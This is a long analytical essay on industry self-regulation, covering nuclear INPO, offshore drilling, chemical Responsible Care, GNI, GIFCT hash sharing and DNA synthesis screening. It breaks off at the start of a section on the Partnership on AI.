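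INPO's explanation became public only because somebody leaked its confidential report. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that INPO blamed the plant's managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other utilities might be doing the same. INPO said that pressure to keep reactors running had contributed to all but one of the industry's significant reactor problems since 1993, and it linked this pressure to competition in the electricity market. Two years later, INPO issued a guide, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004).

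INPO deserves some credit for diagnosing the problem frankly, but it did so after the hole had appeared. Peer pressure had worked well on plants that performed visibly badly, but Davis-Besse produced electricity reliably and had a good reputation, so its peers had less reason to press it.

### The argument over secret grades

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade, whereas an investor can look up a broker's disciplinary record. The secrecy also makes it hard to check INPO's work, for instance by comparing the grades it gave Davis-Besse with what workers found there in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

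INPO replies that plant staff will admit mistakes to visiting engineers, and executives will discuss their failures in front of other executives, only if they trust that the details will stay private. A federal appeals court gave this position some support in 1992, when it allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. INPO does share some information with the regulator, which it meets four times a year and notifies of serious problems at particular plants.

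The case for secrecy is strongest for reports of errors, because each report helps all the other plants, and weaker for the overall grade of a plant that has ignored repeated warnings. Peach Bottom's managers tolerated grades of 4 and 5 for two years while only insiders knew about them, and Pate's criticism seems to have had far more effect once he asked the company to share it.

### New reactor companies

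INPO developed among established utilities, but many of the companies now designing reactors are start-ups. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Five new reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

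A start-up has less to lose than a utility with ten working reactors, but an accident at its plant could hurt every operator, so it is a natural free rider. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so they may eventually bring start-ups into INPO.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh, who was on loan to INPO when President Trump nominated him to the NRC in 2025, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but it was the NRC, not INPO, that shut down the reactors at Peach Bottom.

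### The attempt to copy INPO offshore

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in US waters. President Obama set up the National Oil Spill Commission, which asked whether the oil industry could build its own INPO.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote safety standards for the industry, and the government had turned many of them into regulations. But the API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and it had spent years resisting a rule that would have made every offshore company run a complete safety management system. Industry officials told the inquiry that the API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could already meet. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in US waters as in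 European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both.

The inquiry recommended a new safety institute, separate from the API. Its own staff would audit companies with the help of experts on loan, as at INPO, starting with the riskiest wells. Companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The inquiry saw the institute as a supplement to stronger public regulation. It pointed out that the government, which controlled access to the seabed, could make membership a condition of drilling there.

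It also expected difficulties. Nuclear utilities ran a few known designs at fixed sites, while drilling companies moved from place to place, used many technologies and competed with each other. They might not want a rival's engineers to see their equipment, and they feared that joint safety rules could expose them to antitrust claims.

In 2011 the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, despite the advice to keep the two apart. The Center had a separate governing board. It wrote guidance for audits, accredited the firms that did them, and collected safety data from its members. Its work also affected non-members, because in 2013 the government wrote several of its auditing documents into federal rules and required accredited outsiders to lead the audits.

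So the offshore industry got common standards for audits and some shared data, but much less of what gave INPO its influence. Companies hired audit firms rather than hosting engineers from rival companies, who would have taken what they learned back to their own rigs. The Center had no equivalent of INPO's meetings where chief executives heard each other's grades. Offshore companies also didn't all depend on one insurer, because large ones such as BP could cover most losses themselves. The government could have made up for this by leasing the seabed only to members of the Center, but it left membership voluntary.

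## The chemical industry's code of conduct after Bhopal, from 1984

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed companies to codes on pollution and safety. In the United States, the programme did not require outside audits until 2005. Economists have compared the emissions, accidents and share prices of members and non-members, both before and after that change.

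### From a one-page statement to six codes

Canadian companies had started work before Bhopal. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, and a dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it against them after an accident.

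Bhopal overcame this resistance. The association made the statement a condition of membership, and histories usually date Responsible Care to 1985. Experts from member companies then drafted six codes of practice with 152 elements, covering the handling of chemicals from the laboratory to the waste site. A panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed the codes. Each code went through six or seven drafts on average.

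American companies had the same reputation problem. "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue," said Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything to do with chemicals, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Companies had to take part to stay in the association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output in the late 1990s.

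The American version also had six codes, with more than 100 management practices. They required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

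### Who checked

Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. At first members had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the answers knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. INPO, by contrast, sent inspectors into every nuclear plant and could take its concerns to the public regulator.

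The association applied more pressure from 1996. It told members to fully implement the codes by the end of 1999 and gave a committee of its board the names of those that were lagging. Some companies reportedly resigned rather than do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance, from 1 to 191, and circulate the list among them. Companies could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked that a company had a written plan for events such as a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

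In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. By 1998 members had been reporting progress to their association for years, but when the group repeated the exercise that year, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

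The Canadian association was somewhat stricter. It introduced external verification in 1994 and asked one company to leave because it was not doing the required public outreach.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' toxic emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

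Some chemicals can do far more harm per ton than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much of each a factory must spill to trigger an emergency response. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

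Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms. Members' scores also improved more slowly than other firms', by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small, since annual changes typically varied by about 0.4, but chance alone was unlikely to produce it. King and Lenox then compared each firm only with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes any permanent difference between firms, but few firms changed status, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore more confident that membership brought no benefit than that it did harm.

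Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. But from 1990, when the programme took effect, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox's study had not properly accounted for which companies join. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, they will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. The economists also distrusted a measure of production that the study used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

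Gamper-Rabindran and Finger solved this problem by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of Dow, which might join because regulators in New Jersey were pressing it to clean up a plant there. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By concentrating on this kind of membership, the researchers could estimate the programme's effect separately from a plant's own reasons for joining.

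The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of cuts.

That number deserves some caution. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no average effect on air pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. The draft's raw comparison favours the industry, with the same measure falling by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and 2.6 per cent at others. Members had different plants and faced different legal requirements, so the economists adjusted for these differences, and the result depends heavily on that adjustment. The method also assumes that conditions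 at a company's other plants do not affect pollution at the plant in question. If a company manages all its plants badly, some of the resulting pollution may be wrongly attributed to the programme. Even so, neither version found the average reduction promised in the pollution code.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. To correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a company into the programme but should not affect how often its plants had accidents.

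They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. This implies about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme and about 1.3 with it. A second method, which compared members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would avoid losses of $180 million a year.

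The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The first method also estimates that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, which is more than the fall in accidents of all kinds and is hard to explain. But both methods show an improvement, and this is the best evidence that Responsible Care reduced harm.

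The programme's benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar analysis to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference between members and other companies. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The federal workplace-safety agency had also introduced rules on chemical processes in 1992 that applied to members and non-members alike.

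Companies may have adopted the practices that paid for themselves, which would explain the contrast between accidents and pollution. Preventing explosions protects a company's own workers and equipment, while cutting routine emissions mostly benefits its neighbours.

### Protecting share prices

Responsible Care was also supposed to repair the industry's reputation, and it seems to have done so. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, asked how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and found 92 suitable accidents in which someone died or was injured, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of 735 companies, they estimated how its share price normally moved with the stock market, then measured how far it strayed from that pattern in the five days after an accident at another company.

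Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average fall was about 1.1 per cent, about the same as the fall for the company that had the accident. After the programme began, the effect on other companies was negligible.

Barnett and King found that the number of days since Bhopal did not explain the change, which suggests that investors had not simply stopped thinking about the disaster. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other chemical companies by about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a non-member. This difference disappeared afterwards. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so investors do not seem to have treated membership as a sign of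 a safer firm.

The programme may have done this through public outreach and better emergency response, even though members' pollution was no better. Its first code was about talking to the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he did not expect industry to be safe all the time. The association also improved its emergency information service so that companies could respond faster when something went wrong.

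Barnett and King argue that an accident does less damage to an industry's reputation when people already understand the risk. Suppose a town thinks the chemical plants nearby are equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 5 per cent chance each of an accident in a given year, and so puts the risk at 3 per cent. If one plant then has an accident, the higher figure becomes five times as likely as the lower one, and the town's estimate for the other plants rises to about 4.3 per cent. But if the companies have already convinced the town that the chance is 3 per cent, it learns nothing new from the accident and its estimate does not change, even though the plants are just as dangerous.

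This account is plausible, but share prices are not enough to confirm it. Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, or whether its communication reassured the public.

### Why membership did not reduce pollution

King and Lenox found clear evidence of adverse selection, with dirtier firms more likely to join. They saw no sign that it was getting worse, since dirty firms were not rushing to join after 1990 and clean firms were not leaving to protect their reputations. Adverse selection can explain why members polluted more than other firms, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for it and still found that joining made plants dirtier.

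Free riding explains more, because in Responsible Care both the chance of detection and the penalty were close to zero. A member could file the codes away and carry on as before. Non-members could free ride too, because the programme protected their share prices just as much, so it is a little surprising that membership grew. Some scholars think large companies pressed smaller ones to take part, since chemical makers buy much of their material from each other, but Barnett and King knew of only a few anecdotes to support this.

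Free riding alone would leave members no better than before. For them to get worse, something that had been pushing them to improve must have weakened, and outside pressure is the obvious candidate. Campaigners and officials may have left members alone because they belonged to a respectable programme, and focused on other firms instead. That would fit King and Lenox's finding that improvement sped up among non-members after 1990 but hardly changed among members. This is an inference, because they did not measure outside pressure.

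### The industry's reply

In 2002 the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, asked the industry about his findings (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The industry's spokesman, Terry Yosie, replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. He also mentioned a new compulsory security programme with outside verification, and the recognition Responsible Care had just received at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg. This was a reasonable defence of the programme's direction, but not a challenge to the measurements of the 1990s.

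The Canadian association reported that its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. There is no comparison with non-members, and some of the largest cuts were in chemicals that the law was already phasing out, such as ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons, which fell by 94 per cent. Moffet and colleagues accept that the programme was not responsible for all of the reductions, but the companies and outsiders they interviewed agreed that it had helped to cut emissions at all the members, not only at a few leaders.

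### Adding outside audits

The American Chemistry Council decided in 2002 to make outside certification compulsory. By then, the law covered 75 per cent of the activities in the programme's original codes, up from 13 per cent in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Companies that had already adopted every practice had nothing further to aim for, and some were distancing themselves from the programme.

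Under the new system, each company had to set environmental and safety goals, act on them, check the results and correct what had gone wrong. Accredited auditors visited its headquarters and a selection of its plants. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They then had to renew the certificate every three years. Members could choose either a Responsible Care certificate or one that also covered ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. For either certificate, the auditors certified that a company had a working management system, not that its emissions were below any particular level.

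King later noted, in the article from the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report had credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise". Tests of the reform have been less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. To cancel out industry-wide effects, they compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

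Li, Khanna and Vidovic made the same kind of comparison for accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, using 1,136 plants over the same years, and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Both studies might also miss some of the benefit if companies began preparing for the audits when the association announced them in 2002, because those improvements would fall in the period before certification.

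Still, a large effect should have shown up somewhere, and there are good reasons why the code might not have had one. The law already required much of what the auditors looked for. A company could also pass by showing that it had a sound process for setting goals, even if the goals were modest.

Studies of ISO 14001 on its own have been more favourable. Two of the more careful ones found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though ISO 14001 also covers management systems rather than results. The difference may lie in who seeks certification. Companies that choose ISO 14001 have usually decided to improve or have customers who insist on it, whereas Responsible Care's audits were compulsory for every member of a trade association, including those that had joined mainly for the lobbying.

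## Internet companies and DNA suppliers set shared rules, 2008 to today

Internet companies helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008. It checks its members' respect for human rights by looking at procedures more than results, much as the chemical industry's auditors check safety. Makers of synthetic DNA formed a safety body in 2009, and social media companies formed one to fight terrorist content in 2017. Unlike GNI, both gave their members a shared database to help with the safety work.

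### The Global Network Initiative

In the mid-2000s Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account data that helped them jail a journalist, and Google and Microsoft were criticized for censoring their services in China. The three companies founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human-rights groups, academics and investors. According to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, it was set up to work out how technology companies should deal with growing pressure from governments.

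GNI's principles cover government demands to block content and to hand over users' data. Members promise to ask for the legal basis of a demand, to interpret the demand narrowly, and to consider challenging it in court if it seems unlawful. For example, if police investigating a single week's events ask for five years of someone's emails, the company might hand over only that week's. Members must obey local law, so a company can follow the principles and still give a government most of what it wants.

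Every few years, outside assessors interview each company's staff and study how it handled particular demands. GNI accredits the assessors, who have included Deloitte's Danish firm. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, the company may correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the assessor's report goes to GNI's board, which makes the final decision. The board includes companies as well as campaigners, academics and investors.

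The fourth round, in 2021 and 2022, covered 11 companies, with 114 interviews and 88 cases, an average of eight cases per company, according to GNI (2023). Google alone receives more than 100,000 government requests for user data a year. Eight cases are enough to check whether a company has a working procedure, but too few to measure how often the company follows it.

GNI keeps the assessors' full reports confidential and publishes a summary. In 2014 its board found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all complied with the principles. The digital-rights group Access Now called this a step forward in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. GNI admitted that companies had withheld some information from the assessors by claiming lawyer-client privilege. All five companies passed the second round, and GNI's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent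 Assessments* (2016) defined a pass as "making good faith efforts" to apply the principles and to improve over time. A company could pass without the public learning how often it had given way to a government.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigns

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about secret surveillance that drew on data from several GNI members. Secrecy laws prevented the companies from telling the campaigners in GNI what the government had made them do.

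The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, helped negotiate GNI's creation and was a member from the start. It resigned on 10 October 2013, three months before GNI published its first assessments. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) credited GNI with bringing companies, campaigners and academics together to share what they knew. But EFF was no longer willing to take part when the companies could not reveal serious compromises, and it doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover them.

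This objection would have applied even if every company had behaved well. Yahoo fought one of these surveillance demands in a secret court and lost in 2008. The court published a censored version of its ruling the next year, but the public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until June 2013. An assessor who could not see such cases could not judge whether a company had resisted or given in.

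Two more outside members left in 2016. New York University's business-school centre on human rights left after urging GNI for a year to become stronger, according to its statement *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016). Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member, resigned five months later, stressing that growing surveillance made rigorous checks on companies more important than ever (HRIC, 2016). Campaigners in a multistakeholder body have few ways to punish weak enforcement other than resigning, which somewhat reduces the body's credibility but also leaves it with one fewer internal critic.

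It is hard to tell whether GNI has protected users, because after 2013 the public expected technology companies to resist surveillance whether or not they were members. Apple, which had not joined, fought the FBI in court in 2016 over access to a locked iPhone.

### How companies share fingerprints of terrorist videos

When Facebook removed a terrorist propaganda video, someone could still upload it to YouTube, where moderators had to find and judge it again. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database to spare each other this work, and the following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

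The database holds hashes, which are numbers that a program calculates from files to serve as their fingerprints. Nobody can rebuild a picture or video from its hash, so companies can exchange hashes without circulating the material or any user's data. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so it also matches copies that somebody has shrunk or compressed, as GIFCT explains on its website. A perceptual method called PDQ turns an image into 256 ones and zeros and treats two images as the same if only a few digits differ. Allowing more digits to differ catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

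Suppose a moderator at one company finds a recruitment video. The company calculates the video's hash and adds it to the database, labeled as recruitment. When a user uploads a copy to another member's site, that site's software calculates the same or a nearly identical hash and finds the match. The database does not delete anything, so the second company applies its own rules and may leave the video up.

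### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Users then uploaded copies far faster than moderators could have reviewed them. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those before anyone could see them. So up to 300,000 copies, a fifth of the total, appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. Some were recordings of a screen, which differed so much from the original that Facebook also had to search for matching audio.

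Facebook gave the other members hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions. A shared database helps in an emergency because once one company identifies a new version, the others do not have to find it themselves.

Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies pledged to eliminate terrorist content online. GIFCT was still a loose consortium with no staff of its own to carry out that pledge. On 23 September 2019, at a meeting with government leaders in New York, GIFCT (2019) announced that it would become an independent organisation with an executive director and specialist teams. It also developed a procedure for declaring an emergency, so that members could share hashes of an attacker's footage while it spread.

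The founders stayed in control after GIFCT became independent. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still have permanent board seats and provide the operating budget, although two elected members joined them on the board for 2026. Olson would have expected the largest firms to support the programme in this way. GIFCT made membership dues compulsory in 2025, which should spread the cost a little more evenly.

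The latest figures come from GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), and those for the year before from GIFCT (2025).

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| of which images | about 330,000 | about 329,000 |
| of which videos | about 78,000 | about 79,000 |
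| Share of hashes with feedback from members | about 2% | about 2% |

The database holds about six hashes for every distinct item, because one video can circulate in many versions and a company can fingerprint each version in more than one way. The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in 2025, but the number of distinct items hardly changed. Much of the growth may have come from new versions of material already in the database, though members' deletions could have offset some new items in the count. Six years after the Christchurch attack, the database held 90,772 hashes with that attack's label.

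Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. None of these four is on GIFCT's list of the 23 services that use or connect to the database, so the membership count overstates how many companies use its main tool. X, formerly Twitter and one of GIFCT's four founders, left that year to concentrate on its own safety work. It lost access to the database, but GIFCT could impose no other penalty.

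GIFCT spent $3.2 million in 2025, only about $216,000 of it on the database and emergency response. Members do most of the expensive work themselves, which is finding material and deciding what to do about it.

### What outsiders cannot check

GIFCT publishes how many hashes the database contains, but not how many uploads its members have blocked because another company had already identified the material. The second figure would be the most direct evidence that sharing works. Facebook's 1.2 million blocked uploads are not evidence of this, because Facebook was matching copies of a video it had found on its own site. Common Dreams' *Civil Liberties Groups Warn Proposed EU Terrorist Content Rule* (2019) reported that in February 2019 a group of civil-liberties organisations complained that the public had "no meaningful information" about how well the database worked or how much it restricted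 people's rights.

Outsiders cannot check its accuracy either, because they see totals for each label but not the images and videos that the hashes stand for. About three-quarters of the behavioural labels mark material as glorifying terrorist acts, a category that Just Security's *GIFCT* calls one of the most ambiguous. An extremist celebrating an attack and a journalist reporting it may post the same clip. The hash is identical because it carries no information about why somebody posted the video.

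EFF objects that a mistaken label can spread to every site that relies on the database, and that evidence of war crimes may disappear from all of them at once. It cites the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war in Syria. The Archive estimated that YouTube removed about 13 per cent of videos documenting abuses there, and about 20 per cent once the coronavirus pandemic had forced the company to rely more on software. These were YouTube's own decisions, and outsiders have no way to find out how many of them, if any, spread through the shared database.

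GIFCT responds that each member decides for itself what to do about every match. This protects users only if the member has staff to review matches. Just Security describes a small company that told a 2019 meeting it just wanted a "plug-and-play" list of hashes, because it could not moderate content itself. Such a company is likely to treat another firm's judgement as final. The user may never learn why a video was removed or which company first labelled it. In a letter published by WITNESS (2020), a group that helps people film abuses, campaigners objected that the database offered no remedy for improper removals.

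GIFCT has since made some changes. In its early years, members could record their disagreement with a hash but not delete it. They can now withdraw their own hashes, for instance after another member questions one. GIFCT also commissioned a human-rights assessment in 2021, and it requires new members to let users appeal. Only 2 per cent of hashes have any feedback from other members, though almost all of that feedback agrees with the original label. Many of the remaining hashes can no longer be checked, because GIFCT does not keep the original files and members delete theirs after a time.

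Campaigners also fear that governments will use the database to suppress their opponents. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, an officer at a technology company predicted before the database existed that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard about it. Several rights groups declined to join GIFCT's advisory committee, partly because governments would sit on it. In *Joint Letter to New Executive Director, Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2020), they argued that its structure put independent groups at a disadvantage.

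The objections support audits and appeals more than closing the database. GNI, whose members care strongly about censorship, held a discussion of the subject in October 2025. Its *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports that one participant thought companies would probably put human rights at greater risk by refusing to use such databases, especially where children's safety or the prevention of violence was at stake. An independent researcher with access to a random sample of recent files could at least estimate how many labels are wrong.

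### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Almost all orders are for ordinary research, but somebody could try to buy part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts.

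Five suppliers responded in November 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members are all companies. Under the Harmonized Screening Protocol they agreed on, members compare the whole sequence of every gene order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with public databases, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. An expert has to examine any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Members also check who the customer is, keep records and refuse orders they cannot justify.

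Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, noted in 2022 that members were not tested again. This check is weaker than INPO's regular visits to nuclear plants or even the chemical industry's periodic audits. A supplier could pass the entry test and then let its software fall out of date or give its experts too little time.

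Repeating the test would be difficult. To score a company's accuracy, an examiner needs a list of orders the company should catch and a list it should let through, and experts do not always agree on which orders belong on each list. An IGSC working group described this problem in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* and built a prototype set of test sequences. Independent tests have found gaps in suppliers' screening, including at members of the consortium.

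The five founders had about 80 per cent of the market in 2009, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later estimated its share at roughly 80 per cent too. The two sources may have defined the market differently, but if both estimates are about right, the consortium has grown only about as fast as the industry.

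Eighty per cent coverage gives less protection against the misuse of DNA than against the spread of terrorist videos. If four in five websites block a video, fewer people see it. But a person who wants dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that does not check orders, and has a strong reason to look for one.

### Who pays for screening

Members pay for the software and the experts, and they occasionally lose a sale. Customers with legitimate orders may have to wait while someone examines a false alarm. A supplier outside the consortium can free ride by avoiding these costs and delays and charging less.

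Falling prices make the problem worse. If screening an order costs $5 on average, it adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 gene, but 10 per cent when the same gene sells for $50. Unless screening gets cheaper as fast as DNA does, members will be at a growing disadvantage.

A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove the disadvantage, but governments have moved slowly. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010, a year after the industry's protocol. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in 2025. Suppliers were to vouch for their own compliance. Like the oil inquiry's idea for seabed leases, the plan rewarded careful companies, in this case with federal research money.

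In May 2025, just as the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In February 2026, *Competitive Compliance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still described screening as voluntary. It argues that uniform standards would help innovation and prevent regulatory capture, in which established companies bend the rules in their own favour. Capture is a real risk when members have written the existing protocol and would like their competitors to face the same costs. But without uniform rules, companies that screen bear costs that their competitors can avoid.

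The consortium wrote a detailed screening protocol and won over most of the market within months, but seventeen years later it still had no power over the remaining suppliers. Its rules now closely resemble the voluntary American guidance, so a government that decided to make screening compulsory could start from methods that most large suppliers already use.

### Tools and principles

A company will use a shared tool without being threatened if the tool saves it more work than it adds. A small website that connects its software to GIFCT's database gets the results of years of work by Facebook and YouTube, so nobody has to inspect the website to make sure it uses them. AI developers have some of the same incentive to share information about threats.

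A company usually has to give something up to follow a principle. A GNI member that refuses a government's demand may have to pay lawyers or even leave the country, while most of the benefit goes to the user whose data it protected. The company may gain some goodwill, but only if people hear about the refusal. This is why GNI needs assessors and why the secrecy of their reports matters.

Shared tools have their own free-rider problem with upkeep, so a tool can spread quickly while its accuracy remains uncertain. A member that checks another company's hash uses its own reviewer's time, but if it finds a mistake, the correction also benefits every other member and the person whose video they would have removed. Each member can therefore reasonably wait for another to do the checking. This may be one reason so few hashes have feedback, though GIFCT is also studying other barriers.

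Offering a useful tool can also help an industry body to spread principles. To join GIFCT, a company must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, report regularly on what it removes, let users appeal and commit itself to human rights. In 2025, while working with GIFCT's advisers, six companies made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first reports on removals. Some might have done so anyway, since laws in Europe and elsewhere increasingly require such reports. The tool also gives GIFCT the least influence over the largest companies, which have their own systems and, as X showed, can manage without the shared one.

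DNA screening combines the two. The consortium's pathogen database is a tool that saves each supplier from building its own, and non-profit groups now offer free screening software to any company. But software can only flag an order. The supplier must still pay an expert to investigate and, if the findings are unsatisfactory, turn down a customer who may go to a competitor.

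## The Partnership on AI's first years, 2016 to 2020

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that writes best practices for artificial intelligence. Five technology companies founded it in 2016, and by 2020 it had about 100 members, most of them charities, campaign groups and universities. It could not inspect or punish its members, who disagreed about whether it had changed what the companies did.

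### Five competitors and a promise not to lobby

In 2016, researchers from Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft began discussing a joint group. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, an article from that September, reported that people in the industry worried that regulators would write rules for AI, so the companies wanted a framework for policing themselves. They modeled the group on the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Google and Microsoft had helped to found.

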